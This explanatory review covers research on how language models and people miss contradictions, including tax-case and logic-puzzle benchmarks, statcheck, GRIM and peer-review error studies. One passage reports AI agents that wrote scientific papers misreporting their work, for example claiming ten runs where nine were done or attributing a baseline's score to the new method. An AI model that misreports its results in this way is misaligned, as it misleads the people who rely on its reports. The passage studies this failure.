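Part of the difference may come from how TVIR-Agent writes a report, which is one section at a time. For each new section, the model receives the titles, summaries and structure of the earlier sections, but not their full text. If a summary leaves out a figure, the model no longer has that figure in its input and has nothing to match when it mentions it again. Ma and colleagues suggest another explanation, that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. They tested neither explanation.

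Claude Sonnet 4.5 had far fewer errors per story in ConStory-Bench, 0.37, but that benchmark used different judges and instructions. Reports may also be harder to keep consistent than stories because they contain more figures, and two sources may give different values for the same quantity. A model can then copy each value correctly and still contradict itself.

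## Why do models overlook contradictions in what they read?

A model may work from a client's records, a folder of sources or another model's draft, and any of these can contain contradictions. When recent models are asked to answer a question from such material, without being warned that it might be faulty, they often miss contradictions that they can find when asked to search for them.

### Trick questions

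Early tests of chatbots borrowed the semantic illusion from psychology. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) used 50 new questions written by research assistants. In one, models had to name the famous artist who designed the Sagrada Familia church in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers asked it separately where the church is and counted the first answer as an illusion only if the model said Barcelona.

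A late version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fell for 72% of the questions and rejected 18%. ChatGPT rejected 74% when it ran on GPT-3.5 and 88% on GPT-4. People fell for 64% and rejected 26%, but some of them may not have known the relevant facts, because the researchers describe checking for that knowledge only in the models.

As models became more capable, the illusions became more common and then rarer. Smaller versions of GPT-3 often gave nonsensical or ignorant answers, since a model must be able to identify who designed the church before it can be misled by the question. When the researchers told GPT-3 to think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions, it rejected 54% of the questions, three times as many as without the instruction. But the test included only flawed questions, so the instruction might also have made GPT-3 reject sound ones.

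In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) asked questions containing a wrong word and varied how close its meaning was to that of the right one. One question described the cartoon dog Snoopy as a black and white cat or mouse, and asked which comic strip he appears in. Like people, ChatGPT noticed fewer errors when the wrong word was closer in meaning. Vicuna, a smaller open model, did not show this pattern.

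All of these questions contain external errors, so a model could do well on them because it has learned the facts thoroughly. That knowledge would not help it notice two conflicting statements about a taxpayer it knows nothing about.

### Tax cases that contradict themselves

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, planted contradictions in short cases about US income tax. In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob had no income, and they filed separately, so Alice owed $6,621. When the researchers added a sentence saying the couple filed jointly, GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621.

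They started with 91 sound cases and made 108 versions that contradicted themselves about whether someone was married, how a couple filed, or whether someone had dependents. The two conflicting statements were always at least one sentence apart. In 78 other versions, they removed a figure that the calculation needed, such as the taxpayer's income. Each model received the relevant law, the case and the question, and had to return a dollar amount or, if the facts did not settle the answer, "null".

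In a separate request, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. The model had to label the material "contradiction", "missing" or "none". The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Sound cases: right answer | Figure missing: no answer | Contradiction: no answer | Contradiction: same answer as sound case | Contradiction flagged when checking | Sound cases wrongly flagged as contradictory |
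|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 7.4% | 77.2% | 4.4% |

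An answer counted as correct, or as matching the sound case, if it was within 10% of the correct tax. The four most accurate models declined to answer in at most 15% of the contradictory cases. In 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, they gave the answer to the sound case, with no sign that anything was wrong. Most of their other answers were different amounts, and some of these may have come from using the added statement instead of the original one.

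The same four models declined more often when a figure was missing than when facts contradicted each other. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing income stops the calculation because one step has no value to use. A contradiction leaves the model with a value for every step, so it can pick one and continue. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. The missing facts were also all numbers, while the contradictory ones were all categories, so the kind of fact might explain part of the difference.

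It is also unclear whether the models failed to detect the contradictions or detected them but didn't report them. A model that detected both statements and treated one as a correction of the other could not report this, because it could return only a number or "null", and the researchers did not record the models' reasoning. The distinction matters for explaining why the contradictions went unreported, though not for a tax program that simply takes the number and files the return.

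The two least accurate models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered without reasoning first, which probably explains why they got most of the sound cases wrong. Claude often declined contradictory cases, which Sadowski and Chudziak attribute to general uncertainty. But it declined 43.2% of them and only 16.5% of the sound cases. Some of that difference was probably a response to the contradictions, unless the sound cases behind the contradictory versions were unusually hard for Claude.

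### The same model, asked to check

When asked to check the facts, the four most accurate models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini, which had calculated Alice's tax without mentioning a contradiction, now identified that the case had the couple filing both jointly and separately.

The models flagged at most 5.5% of the sound cases as contradictory, so they had not simply become readier to find fault. That rate gives GPT-5 mini a d′ of about 2.3 and Kimi K2.5 about 2.7. The improvement did not come from having a second try either. Sadowski and Chudziak checked whether disagreement among each model's three answers to the tax question could be a sign of a faulty case. For the same four models, it would have caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. More varied answers might have caught more, because some of the models ran with settings that keep their answers nearly the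 same each time.

The models also labelled 80% of the sound cases as "missing" some fact, often citing details that a strict tax adviser might ask for, such as the taxpayer's age. A user who withheld the answer after every such complaint would block most of the sound cases. Sadowski and Chudziak therefore tried withholding the answer only when a model found a contradiction. With this rule, the six models declined 71% to 83% of the contradictory cases, and accuracy on the sound ones fell by at most 5.1 percentage points.

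The four models caught some types of contradiction more often than others. They flagged at least 94% of the conflicts over how a couple filed, 78% to 83% of those over marriage, and only 30% to 59% of those over dependents. The conflicts over dependents count as contradictions only under the looser of the two standards described earlier, because a person can have a child and no dependents if the child is too old or self-supporting. Some of the misses in this group may therefore be correct readings of the law.

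As with the faulty proof steps described earlier, the models could make the judgement, but while doing another task they either did not make it or did not act on it.

### Contradictory premises

Logic puzzles remove the legal detail. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open models, small enough to run on a single graphics card, chains of rules about meaningless names. Simplified, one puzzle goes like this:

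1. If A holds then B holds, if B then C, if C then D, if D then E, and if E then F.
2. A holds.
3. C is false.
4. Is F true? Answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

The rules lead from A to F in five steps, but they pass through C, which the puzzle says is false. The researchers counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The models could follow chains easily. All seven instruction-tuned models, which answer directly rather than reasoning at length, solved every puzzle without a contradiction, even with 128 steps. When there was a contradiction, the five smaller models got none of their 40 puzzles right, and the two larger models got one right out of a combined 640.

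The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Four of the smaller ones did better when the contradictory statement came at the end, just before the question. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, scored 90% with the statement at the end and 55% with it at the beginning. But two of the larger ones did better when the statement came first, so models don't always attend most to what they read last.

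Islam and colleagues point out that their test is seriously limited because the instructions never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when the premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so a model could have noticed the conflict and still defensibly answered "True". The zeros show that these models do not object to contradictory premises without being told to, but they do not show that the models cannot detect them.

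Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, avoided this problem by offering "inconsistent" as an answer. They described maps of invented places with conflicting statements about distance and direction, then asked where one place lay relative to another. Over 380 questions, GPT-4o answered "inconsistent" 15% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 38%, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini did so 58% and 99% of the time, respectively. These scores cover only contradictory maps, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would get 100%.

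GPT-4o may have failed at an earlier step than the models in the logic puzzles. When Lin and colleagues gave it a consistent map in the same form, it got more than 70% of the directions wrong, while o4-mini got almost all of them right. A model that cannot work out where places are is unlikely to notice that their locations conflict. In the terms used for human readers, GPT-4o had trouble representing what the statements implied. The small models in the logic puzzles could work out the implications, but either did not compare them with the contradictory statement or did not report the conflict.

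Some models write down the conflict, then ignore it and keep reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) calls this kind of persistence "logic inertia". In a typical failure, the premises were that A implies B, that A is true and that B is false. GPT-4o often noted the inconsistency while checking the premises, then concluded that B must be true because A was true. It had completed the first three steps of noticing but not the last. People who found a contradiction and explained it away stopped at a similar point, but unlike GPT-4o, they had an explanation for the conflict.

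In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, the scores of three small models fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers added a contradiction, while GPT-4o scored 56%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the small models had to answer every question about a case correctly to get any credit, while GPT-4o was scored on each question separately. The researchers also counted "false" as the right answer to every question about contradictory premises, so a model could score a point by answering "false" without noticing the contradiction.

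### Searching a whole document

A model asked to find contradictions in a document is told what to look for but not where to look. ContraDoc, the collection of documents introduced earlier, tests this. It has 449 documents with one planted contradictory sentence each and 442 with none. The documents average about 38 sentences, and one of that length has roughly 700 pairs of sentences to compare, far more than a short tax case.

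Tan and colleagues asked two models to say whether each document contradicted itself and, if so, to quote the conflicting sentences. They also tried asking each model to review its answer and change the answer unless it was very confident. The last column of the table gives the share of inconsistent documents for which the model quoted the planted sentence, and d′ is calculated from the two columns before it.

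| Model and method | Recall | Consistent documents wrongly flagged | d′ | Planted sentence quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked once | 76.3% | 39.9% | 1.0 | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o, after review | 67.0% | 14.4% | 1.5 | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, asked once | 61.6% | 25.4% | 1.0 | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, after review | 26.7% | 11.9% | 0.6 | 19.6% |

When asked once, GPT-4o and Llama were equally good at telling inconsistent documents from consistent ones, although Tan and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the strong model and Llama as the weak one. GPT-4o had higher recall because it flagged more documents as inconsistent, whether or not they were. Reviewing the answer made GPT-4o better at distinguishing the documents but made Llama worse.

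GPT-4o's recall also overstates how many contradictions it found. In about 30% of the inconsistent documents it flagged, it did not quote the planted sentence, so it may have been right by luck. If only one document in ten contained a contradiction, fewer than one in five of GPT-4o's flags would be right.

Tan and colleagues then joined faulty documents in pairs, so that each new document had two planted sentences. They asked GPT-4o about each one several times and pooled the sentences it quoted. It flagged 88% of these documents and quoted 39% of the planted sentences on average, but it quoted both in only 4.6% of documents. If finding one sentence had no effect on finding the other, GPT-4o should have quoted both in about 15%. It probably fell short because the instructions asked whether the document contained *any* contradiction, and one is enough to answer "yes".

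They tried to fix this by deleting the sentences the model had quoted and asking again until it found nothing more, then having it review the full list. In documents with one planted sentence, this raised the rate at which GPT-4o quoted that sentence only from 53.6% to 57.1%.

Both models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the best current models. But a newer model can still miss many contradictions in long texts. For example, o4-mini missed 45% of the errors planted in stories. The models that checked the tax cases had a much easier search, because they had only a few sentences of facts and a question that made clear which facts mattered.

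### Do models read in a good-enough way?

Models and people make some of the same mistakes, and a few researchers have proposed that they make them for the same reason. Cong and Rayz, in *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, tested this with comparative illusions, the sentences that seem to make sense until someone asks what they compare. They used three versions of each sentence:

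- an ordinary comparison, "More Brazilians made sandwiches than Americans did";
- a strong illusion, which ends "than the Americans did";
- a weak illusion, which ends "than the American did".

In an earlier study, people rated the ordinary version most acceptable, at about 6.5 out of 7, followed by the strong illusion at 5.5 and the weak one at 4.5. GPT-4o-mini's average ratings followed the same order, at 5.55, 5.50 and 5.10, but the gap between the first two is so small that it could easily be chance.

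Cong and Rayz also asked 24 people and GPT-4o-mini who had made fewer sandwiches. After the strong illusion, people answered "the Americans" 91% of the time and the model did so 89% of the time. Hardly anyone chose "none of the above". Cong and Rayz interpret this as shallow processing, because the answer repeats the words just before "did". But someone who had carefully worked out what the writer probably meant could give the same answer, so the result is consistent with both good-enough processing and the repairs that noisy-channel accounts predict.

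Another way to test a model is to measure how unexpected it finds a word, its *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding text)

Surprisal measures how unlikely a word is: a word with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in eight has 3 bits. If models are fooled as people are, "did" should be least surprising in the ordinary comparison. In the models Cong and Rayz measured, it tended to be least surprising in the strong illusion. They suggest that the illusion fooled the models even more than it fools people. But the reason may only be that "did" is more likely after "the Americans" than after "Americans".

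Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, found less resemblance between models and people. They tested four models on comparative illusions, on depth-charge sentences such as the one about head injuries, and on a grammatical illusion, "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". "Ever" needs a correctly placed negative word. The "no" here is in the wrong place, but people reading quickly often accept the sentence.

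For each illusion, the researchers compared the sentence with a similar one that people clearly reject. A model fooled in the same way as people should score the illusion as less surprising than the rejected sentence. No model did this throughout, but the models did it more often with the grammatical illusion than with the two that depend on meaning. With the comparative illusion, only BERT and RoBERTa, two older models, behaved like people, and only when the researchers scored the whole sentence rather than a single word.

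One of the four models was the same version of GPT-3 that fell for 72% of the trick questions in Hagendorff and colleagues' study. Wrong facts therefore fooled it more easily than they fool people, but comparative illusions didn't fool it in the way they fool people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the four models also lacked the knowledge of language needed to interpret such sentences without error, so they weren't careful literal readers either.

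### An apple that Megan did not eat

Most of these illusions occur within a single sentence. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a kind that is closer to a contradiction between two parts of a text. In one Dutch story, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple. The next morning, she "again" eats an apple. The word "again" implies that she has eaten an apple before, which doesn't fit the story.

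In eye-tracking experiments, people read a story whose last sentence contained the words "again" and "apple". They read that sentence more easily if the story had already mentioned an apple than if it had mentioned only pears, even when the character, Megan, had not eaten the apple. Psychologists call this a *coherence illusion*. They suppose that "again" and "apple" act as cues that call up similar items from memory, including ones that don't really match.

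Takmaz and colleagues measured the surprisal of "apple" in ten models whose training data included Dutch text. It was lowest when Megan had eaten an apple, higher when the only apple in the story was one she did not eat, and highest when the story mentioned only pears. So the models' predictions were sensitive to the inconsistency, but less so when the story mentioned an apple she did not eat. The researchers compared two of the models with the eye-tracking data and found that people tended to look longer at words with higher surprisal.

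There is a simpler explanation for the models' results. A language model tends to give a word a higher probability once that word has appeared in the text, whether or not it is relevant. Takmaz and colleagues discuss this tendency and regard it as related to the human illusion, but it could produce the same result in a model that made no use of "again". Replacing "again" with a word such as "then" would help separate the two explanations. If mentioning the uneaten apple lowered the surprisal just as much, the effect would have little to do with checking whether the story is coherent.

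The researchers also examined the attention mechanism of a small Dutch model, which consists of many units called *heads*. They picked out the 25 heads that behaved most differently depending on whether the inconsistent story mentioned an apple. Switching off these heads changed the surprisal of "apple" in every version except the one with only pears. It also affected the results for stories with two characters and stories built around "too" instead of "again".

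Takmaz and colleagues conclude that this model uses a "shared mechanism" across different kinds of story. The experiment does not show that people use it too.

They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just after it had read "apple". The classifier correctly identified which of four versions of the story the model had read 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This figure may be slightly high because they chose the best result on the test stories. Still, the model's internal activity seems to contain information about whether the story fits together, even when its predictions only partly reflect it.

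### Similar errors and a shared mechanism

A person may overlook a contradiction because they have forgotten the earlier statement. A model usually still has that statement in its input, so it can make the same error for a different reason.

Good-enough processing also describes how readers save effort. A model that answers without reasoning cannot save effort this way, because it runs the same layers of calculation for every token, however odd the sentence is. Reasoning models can stop reasoning early, so the comparison may suit them better. GPT-4o also behaved as if one contradiction were enough when it searched the paired documents, but the wording of its instructions is enough to explain that.

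The closest resemblance between people and models is that both Singer and colleagues' readers and the models in the tax study did much better when asked directly about a conflict. But a direct question probably prompts a person to search their memory, whereas it changes which words a model is likely to produce next. A model asked about tax will likely give an amount, and will likely compare the facts only if asked whether they are consistent.

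Researchers could test whether models and people share a mechanism by changing something that affects people in an unusual way and checking whether it affects models the same way. For example, people catch more false facts in main clauses than in subordinate ones. If a model showed the same pattern, with word frequency and repetition held constant, that would be better evidence than a similar overall error rate. Comparisons of strong and weak impostors are one such test, and the results differed between ChatGPT and Vicuna, so a finding about one model may not hold for another.

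## Why do inconsistent numbers survive review?

A wrong number can look just like a right one, as in the invented trial report, and the conflict may go unnoticed until someone adds, divides or applies a formula. A reader might question a hospital that enrolled 12,500 patients, but won't question 125 in place of 105.

Psychologists have little direct evidence on how readers check numbers. The best-known experiments on missed errors used wrong names, objects and events, not wrong totals. If good-enough processing applies to figures, readers may keep only a rough idea of each one, such as "nearly 500", which is enough to follow the text but too vague to check a sum. This is a guess based on experiments with words such as "cider" and "beer", and it would need to be tested with numbers.

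Published scientific articles provide better evidence because authors, peer reviewers and editors have usually read them before publication, and anyone can recalculate some of the numbers from others on the same page.

### Recalculating p-values

Psychologists usually report a statistical test as three linked numbers. The *test statistic* compares the size of an effect with the random variation in the data, and the *degrees of freedom* reflect how much data went into the test. Together they determine the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below .05. If the three numbers don't agree, the article contradicts itself within a single line.

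*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "F(2,56) = 1.203, p < .001". The result looks normal, and few readers could tell by looking that a test statistic of 1.203 gives a p-value of about .31. The writer may have meant 12.03, in which case p is below .001 and the only mistake is a misplaced decimal point.

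The researchers automated the check with a program called statcheck. It converts an article to plain text, finds results in the American Psychological Association's standard format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It allows for rounding. With 28 degrees of freedom, for example, a t statistic of 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which seems to conflict with a printed "p < .05". But a statistic printed as 2.0 could be as high as 2.05, which gives .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

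Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals and found 258,105 results in 16,695 of them. About 9.7% of the p-values were inconsistent. Of the articles with results, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency, and 12.9% had at least one *gross* inconsistency, meaning one that changed whether the result was significant.

The figure of one half includes some trivial errors and false alarms. The researchers tested statcheck against an earlier manual check of 49 articles. Statcheck flagged 56 of the 775 results it could read. Eleven of these were p-values printed as ".000", which is technically impossible but harmless, and another 11 had been properly adjusted for running several tests. Statcheck found gross inconsistencies in 1.0% of results, compared with 0.9% in the manual check. The 12.9% figure is therefore more useful for judging how often an article's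 conclusions might be affected, although statcheck can't distinguish a main result from a minor one.

Articles with more numbers had more chances to contain an error. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had one of the lowest error rates per p-value, 9.0%, but the highest share of articles with an error, 57.6%, because its articles reported more tests. If each p-value had independently had a 9.0% chance of being wrong, an article with 19 results, the journal's median, would have had an 83% chance of containing an error. The lower actual share suggests that errors cluster in certain articles, perhaps because only some authors check their numbers.

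Gross inconsistencies were also more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as non-significant (0.97%). Nuijten and colleagues suggest that authors may deliberately round a p-value down to get it below .05, that journals may be more likely to publish articles whose errors happen to produce a significant result, or that authors may fail to double-check a number that matches their expectations. The last explanation resembles what good-enough accounts predict for sentences, which is that people stop checking once the meaning seems sensible, but the data cannot show which explanation is right.

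### Means that cannot exist

Statcheck needs a complete test result, but the check described in *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) needs only a mean and the number of answers averaged. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

Suppose 20 people rate a treatment from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, and the article gives their mean rating as 3.47. The 20 ratings must add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings can give a mean of 3.47.

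The test does not show which number is wrong. If one person skipped the question, 19 ratings adding up to 66 would give a mean of 3.47. The mean would then be correct, and the error would be the claim that 20 people answered.

GRIM works best with small samples. A mean reported to two decimal places has 100 possible endings, from .00 to .99, and 20 whole-number answers can produce only 20 of them. A randomly wrong ending would therefore fail the test about 80% of the time. With 50 answers, it would fail about half the time, and with 100 answers every ending is possible, so the test can't detect any errors. Averaging several questions has the same effect as adding people, because five answers from each of 20 people make 100 answers.

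Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent psychology articles and could apply it to only 71. Of those, 36 had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had more than one. An impossible mean may come from a typing error or an unreported missing answer, so these figures do not show how many articles reached a wrong conclusion.

### What reviewers catch

Nobody can calculate reviewers' recall (the share of errors they catch) from published articles alone, because the errors that reviewers caught and authors corrected no longer appear in them. Medical researchers have measured recall more directly by planting errors in manuscripts.

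Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, altered a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They randomly varied whether reviewers knew who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring a signature affected how many errors reviewers detected, so having to sign apparently did not make them more thorough.

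In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors planted in it. One group attended training before the later papers, another studied a training package alone, and a control group did neither. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper.

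On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training had only small effects. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

The error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Perhaps reviewers who found the error rejected the paper because of it, or perhaps those who already disliked the paper looked harder for reasons to reject it.

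Most of these planted errors were not contradictions. A paper can describe a trial that assigned patients badly and still be consistent. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports an earlier experiment that came closer to testing for contradictions, in which 68% of the reviewers of a fictitious manuscript failed to realise that its results did not support its conclusions. An unsupported conclusion is still a weaker fault than one that contradicts the results.

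*Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015) paired each of 50 retracted clinical trial reports with an unretracted one from the same journal. Three scientists, who did not know which reports had been retracted, searched all 100 for statements that contradicted each other mathematically or logically. They counted a contradiction only if all three and a senior colleague agreed that nothing in the report could explain it.

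They found 479 contradictions, 348 of them in the retracted reports. Of the 50 reports that journals had not retracted, 24 had at least one. This share is close to those found with statcheck and GRIM in psychology, although each method checks for different errors and the match is partly luck.

The three scientists often found different contradictions:

| Who found the contradiction | Number | Share |
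|---|---|---|
| One of the three scientists | 299 | 62% |
| Two of them | 78 | 16% |
| All three | 69 | 14% |
| Only the senior colleague, afterwards | 33 | 7% |

By these counts, each scientist found on average about 46% of the contradictions that the team eventually accepted. Their true recall was probably lower, because only one scientist found many of the contradictions, so more readers would likely have found more. The scientists were only looking for contradictions, and they typically spent 23 minutes on a report. Peer reviewers also have to judge whether the study is important and its methods are sound.

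Readers seldom pointed out the contradictions after publication either. Thirteen of the 100 reports had attracted a critical letter or editorial, and only two of those mentioned any of the contradictions.

### Numbers that contradict nothing

Statcheck and GRIM compare numbers with other numbers in the same article, so they cannot detect a wrong number that is consistent with the rest of the article. Suppose a researcher tests a new method and an old one, and by mistake reports the old method's error rate as the new one's. The sentence will be coherent, and if the researcher calculates the percentage improvement from the wrong figure, the two numbers will agree. This is an external error, because the number conflicts only with the records of the experiment.

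The same mistake can also cause a contradiction. If the summary has the wrong error rate and a later table has the right one, a careful reader can find the conflict without the records. If both places have the wrong figure, the reader would need the records to find the mistake.

Readers rarely see the records behind human research, but AI *agents*, language models that can run programs and work through long tasks by themselves, often leave records of their work. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used these records to trace numbers in scientific papers written by agents. The papers came from a benchmark called Into the Unknown, in which nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the physical and computational sciences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the integrity of the 135 resulting papers, and only 21 passed.

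The judge seldom found outright cheating. When it checked whether agents had typed in results by hand instead of computing them, it found this only 1% of the time. But when it compared the paper with the program code, it found a mismatch 52% of the time, and when it tried to trace numbers to the agent's output, it could not do so 38% of the time. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. In another case, the agent claimed ten runs but had done nine.

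Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand to see what was wrong with individual numbers. The annotators saw each number in context, along with the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and could consult other files. They labelled 158 as traceable to the right result and 45 as settings or extraction errors rather than results. The remaining 53 had no proper support. Of those, 47 matched a value in the files that belonged to something else, and the annotators found no source for the other six.

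That makes 89% of the unsupported numbers, or 81% after correcting for how the researchers chose the sample. In one paper, an accuracy score of 0.9992 belonged to the baseline, the ordinary method used for comparison, not the new method. In others, an agent presented a standard deviation as an error rate or the result of one run as the average of three. One reported "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

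Annotators found 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers somewhere in the files. This alone doesn't establish Alfaqeeh and colleagues' conclusion that agents mostly misattribute real numbers rather than invent them, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match something. When the researchers created wrong values by adding seven to the last digit of each reported number, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, about 88% matched an entry in the files. So even if agents had invented all 53 numbers, one might expect about 47 to match.

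The kinds of match are better evidence of misattribution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe only a few matches with unrelated lines such as the timer, and made-up numbers would match a closely related result less often. Only 19% of the made-up numbers matched an entry whose description resembled the claim closely enough to pass the researchers' threshold. Misattribution is therefore probably common in these papers, but "four in five" is not a reliable estimate of how common it is.

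### Why finding the number is not enough

The obvious check on a reported number, searching the files for it, accepts nearly every misattributed number because those numbers do appear in the files. In the researchers' two test samples, this check accepted 95% and 87% of the unsupported claims. One reported result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match in context was a setting the agent had chosen before the experiment.

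Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number with the words that describe each entry:

score = shared words ÷ (√words in either × √words around the claim)

Suppose the text around a claim has eight distinct content words, an entry's description has four, and they share three. They have nine different words between them, so the score is 3 ÷ (√9 × √8), or about 0.35. The checker's minimum score is 0.12. An entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487 scored 0.38 against a sentence about half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the checker accepted the claim. The 0.1000 scored 0.11, so it failed.

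A wrong number might also score well by chance if the files contain many similar results with similar labels. The checker guards against this by trying ten nearby values in place of the reported one. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It accepts the claim only if the reported value scores higher than all ten. This step cut the share of made-up values that the checker accepted from 19% to 1.3%. It did not improve the checker's precision on the labelled claims, and it lowered recall.

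The researchers compared the checker with an LLM verifier, Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the verifier the same labelling guide and the same three entries for each claim that the annotators received. The table covers the 211 labelled results.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 158 (100%) | 50 (94%) |
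| Checker | 78 (49%) | 7 (13%) |
| LLM verifier | about 150 (95%) | 19 (36%) |

The LLM accepted almost three times as many unsupported numbers as the checker, but it was better at telling supported numbers from unsupported ones. With "accept" as the response, d′ was about 2.0 for the LLM and 1.1 for the checker. The checker accepted fewer unsupported numbers largely because it accepted so few numbers of any kind. The d′ values are rough because the researchers deliberately added claims that the checker had accepted, and because the LLM relied on the checker's search to find the entries it judged. Of the 52 claims that both accepted and that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 were traceable.

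An organisation could rely on the checker to confirm numbers but not to reject them, because most of the numbers it did not accept were traceable. The share was 57% after weighting in the sample set aside for a final test, and 72% in the earlier sample. Many of these traceable numbers came from sentences that reported several results at once, or from files with vague labels.

An accepted number can still contradict the rest of the paper. An agent might correctly trace a total to one run and its parts to another, and the parts might not add up to the total. The agent would miss this contradiction if it only traced each number separately, but would find it by recalculating the total.

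### Headline numbers

The AI judge looked at so few numbers that it may have missed some untraceable ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker on 99 of the 135 papers. On average, it accepted 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents.

Claude Opus 5.5 was among those seven, at 14%, yet the judge gave its papers almost the same integrity score as Sol's. The checker could assess an average of about 150 numbers per paper, but only two or three of the judge's criteria for each paper were about tracing numbers. Those criteria mostly covered headline results, which Opus usually reported correctly.

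The checker fails to confirm many good numbers, so an unconfirmed number is not necessarily bad. When the researchers read 14 of the unconfirmed numbers by hand, they could trace some of them, and found others that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. They treat the explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, the judge was checking the numbers most likely to be correct, and a human reviewer who verifies the summary and skims the tables would do the same.

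## How many contradictions do human reviewers of AI text catch?

Few studies have counted the contradictions that people miss in AI-written text, because researchers must first know how many the text contains. The most direct count is in the appendix to *Lost in Stories*. Li and colleagues planted errors to test the program that searched their stories for errors, then gave the same test to two professional writers, who found at best about one in six.

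### Two novelists and a thousand errors

Qwen3-235B, a large open model, wrote 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors. The two writers, who publish novels online, worked independently. They first studied a list of error types, so they knew what kinds of contradictions to look for. They then read each story in full and, for every error they found, copied out both conflicting passages and added an explanation.

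As in the main benchmark, the program used o4-mini to extract passages that might conflict, compare them in pairs and quote both sides of each contradiction. It had separate instructions for each of five types of error. The instructions for factual details, for example, mention changing eye colours, misspelled names, and ages that don't fit the passage of time. For each contradiction, the program also recorded the reason and the exact position of both quotations, so a person could look them up.

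The table compares the program with the average of the two writers. There were 200 planted errors of each type.

| Type of error | Program: recall | Program: precision | Writers: recall | Writers: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 60.5% | 96.0% | 24.2% | 89.1% |
| Factual details | 62.5% | 84.5% | 6.8% | 84.1% |
| Narrative coherence | 35.0% | 92.1% | 9.0% | 58.6% |
| Timing | 60.0% | 81.6% | 20.3% | 46.3% |
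| The story's world | 57.0% | 91.2% | 9.0% | 68.6% |
| All | 55.0% | 88.4% | 13.9% | 66.0% |

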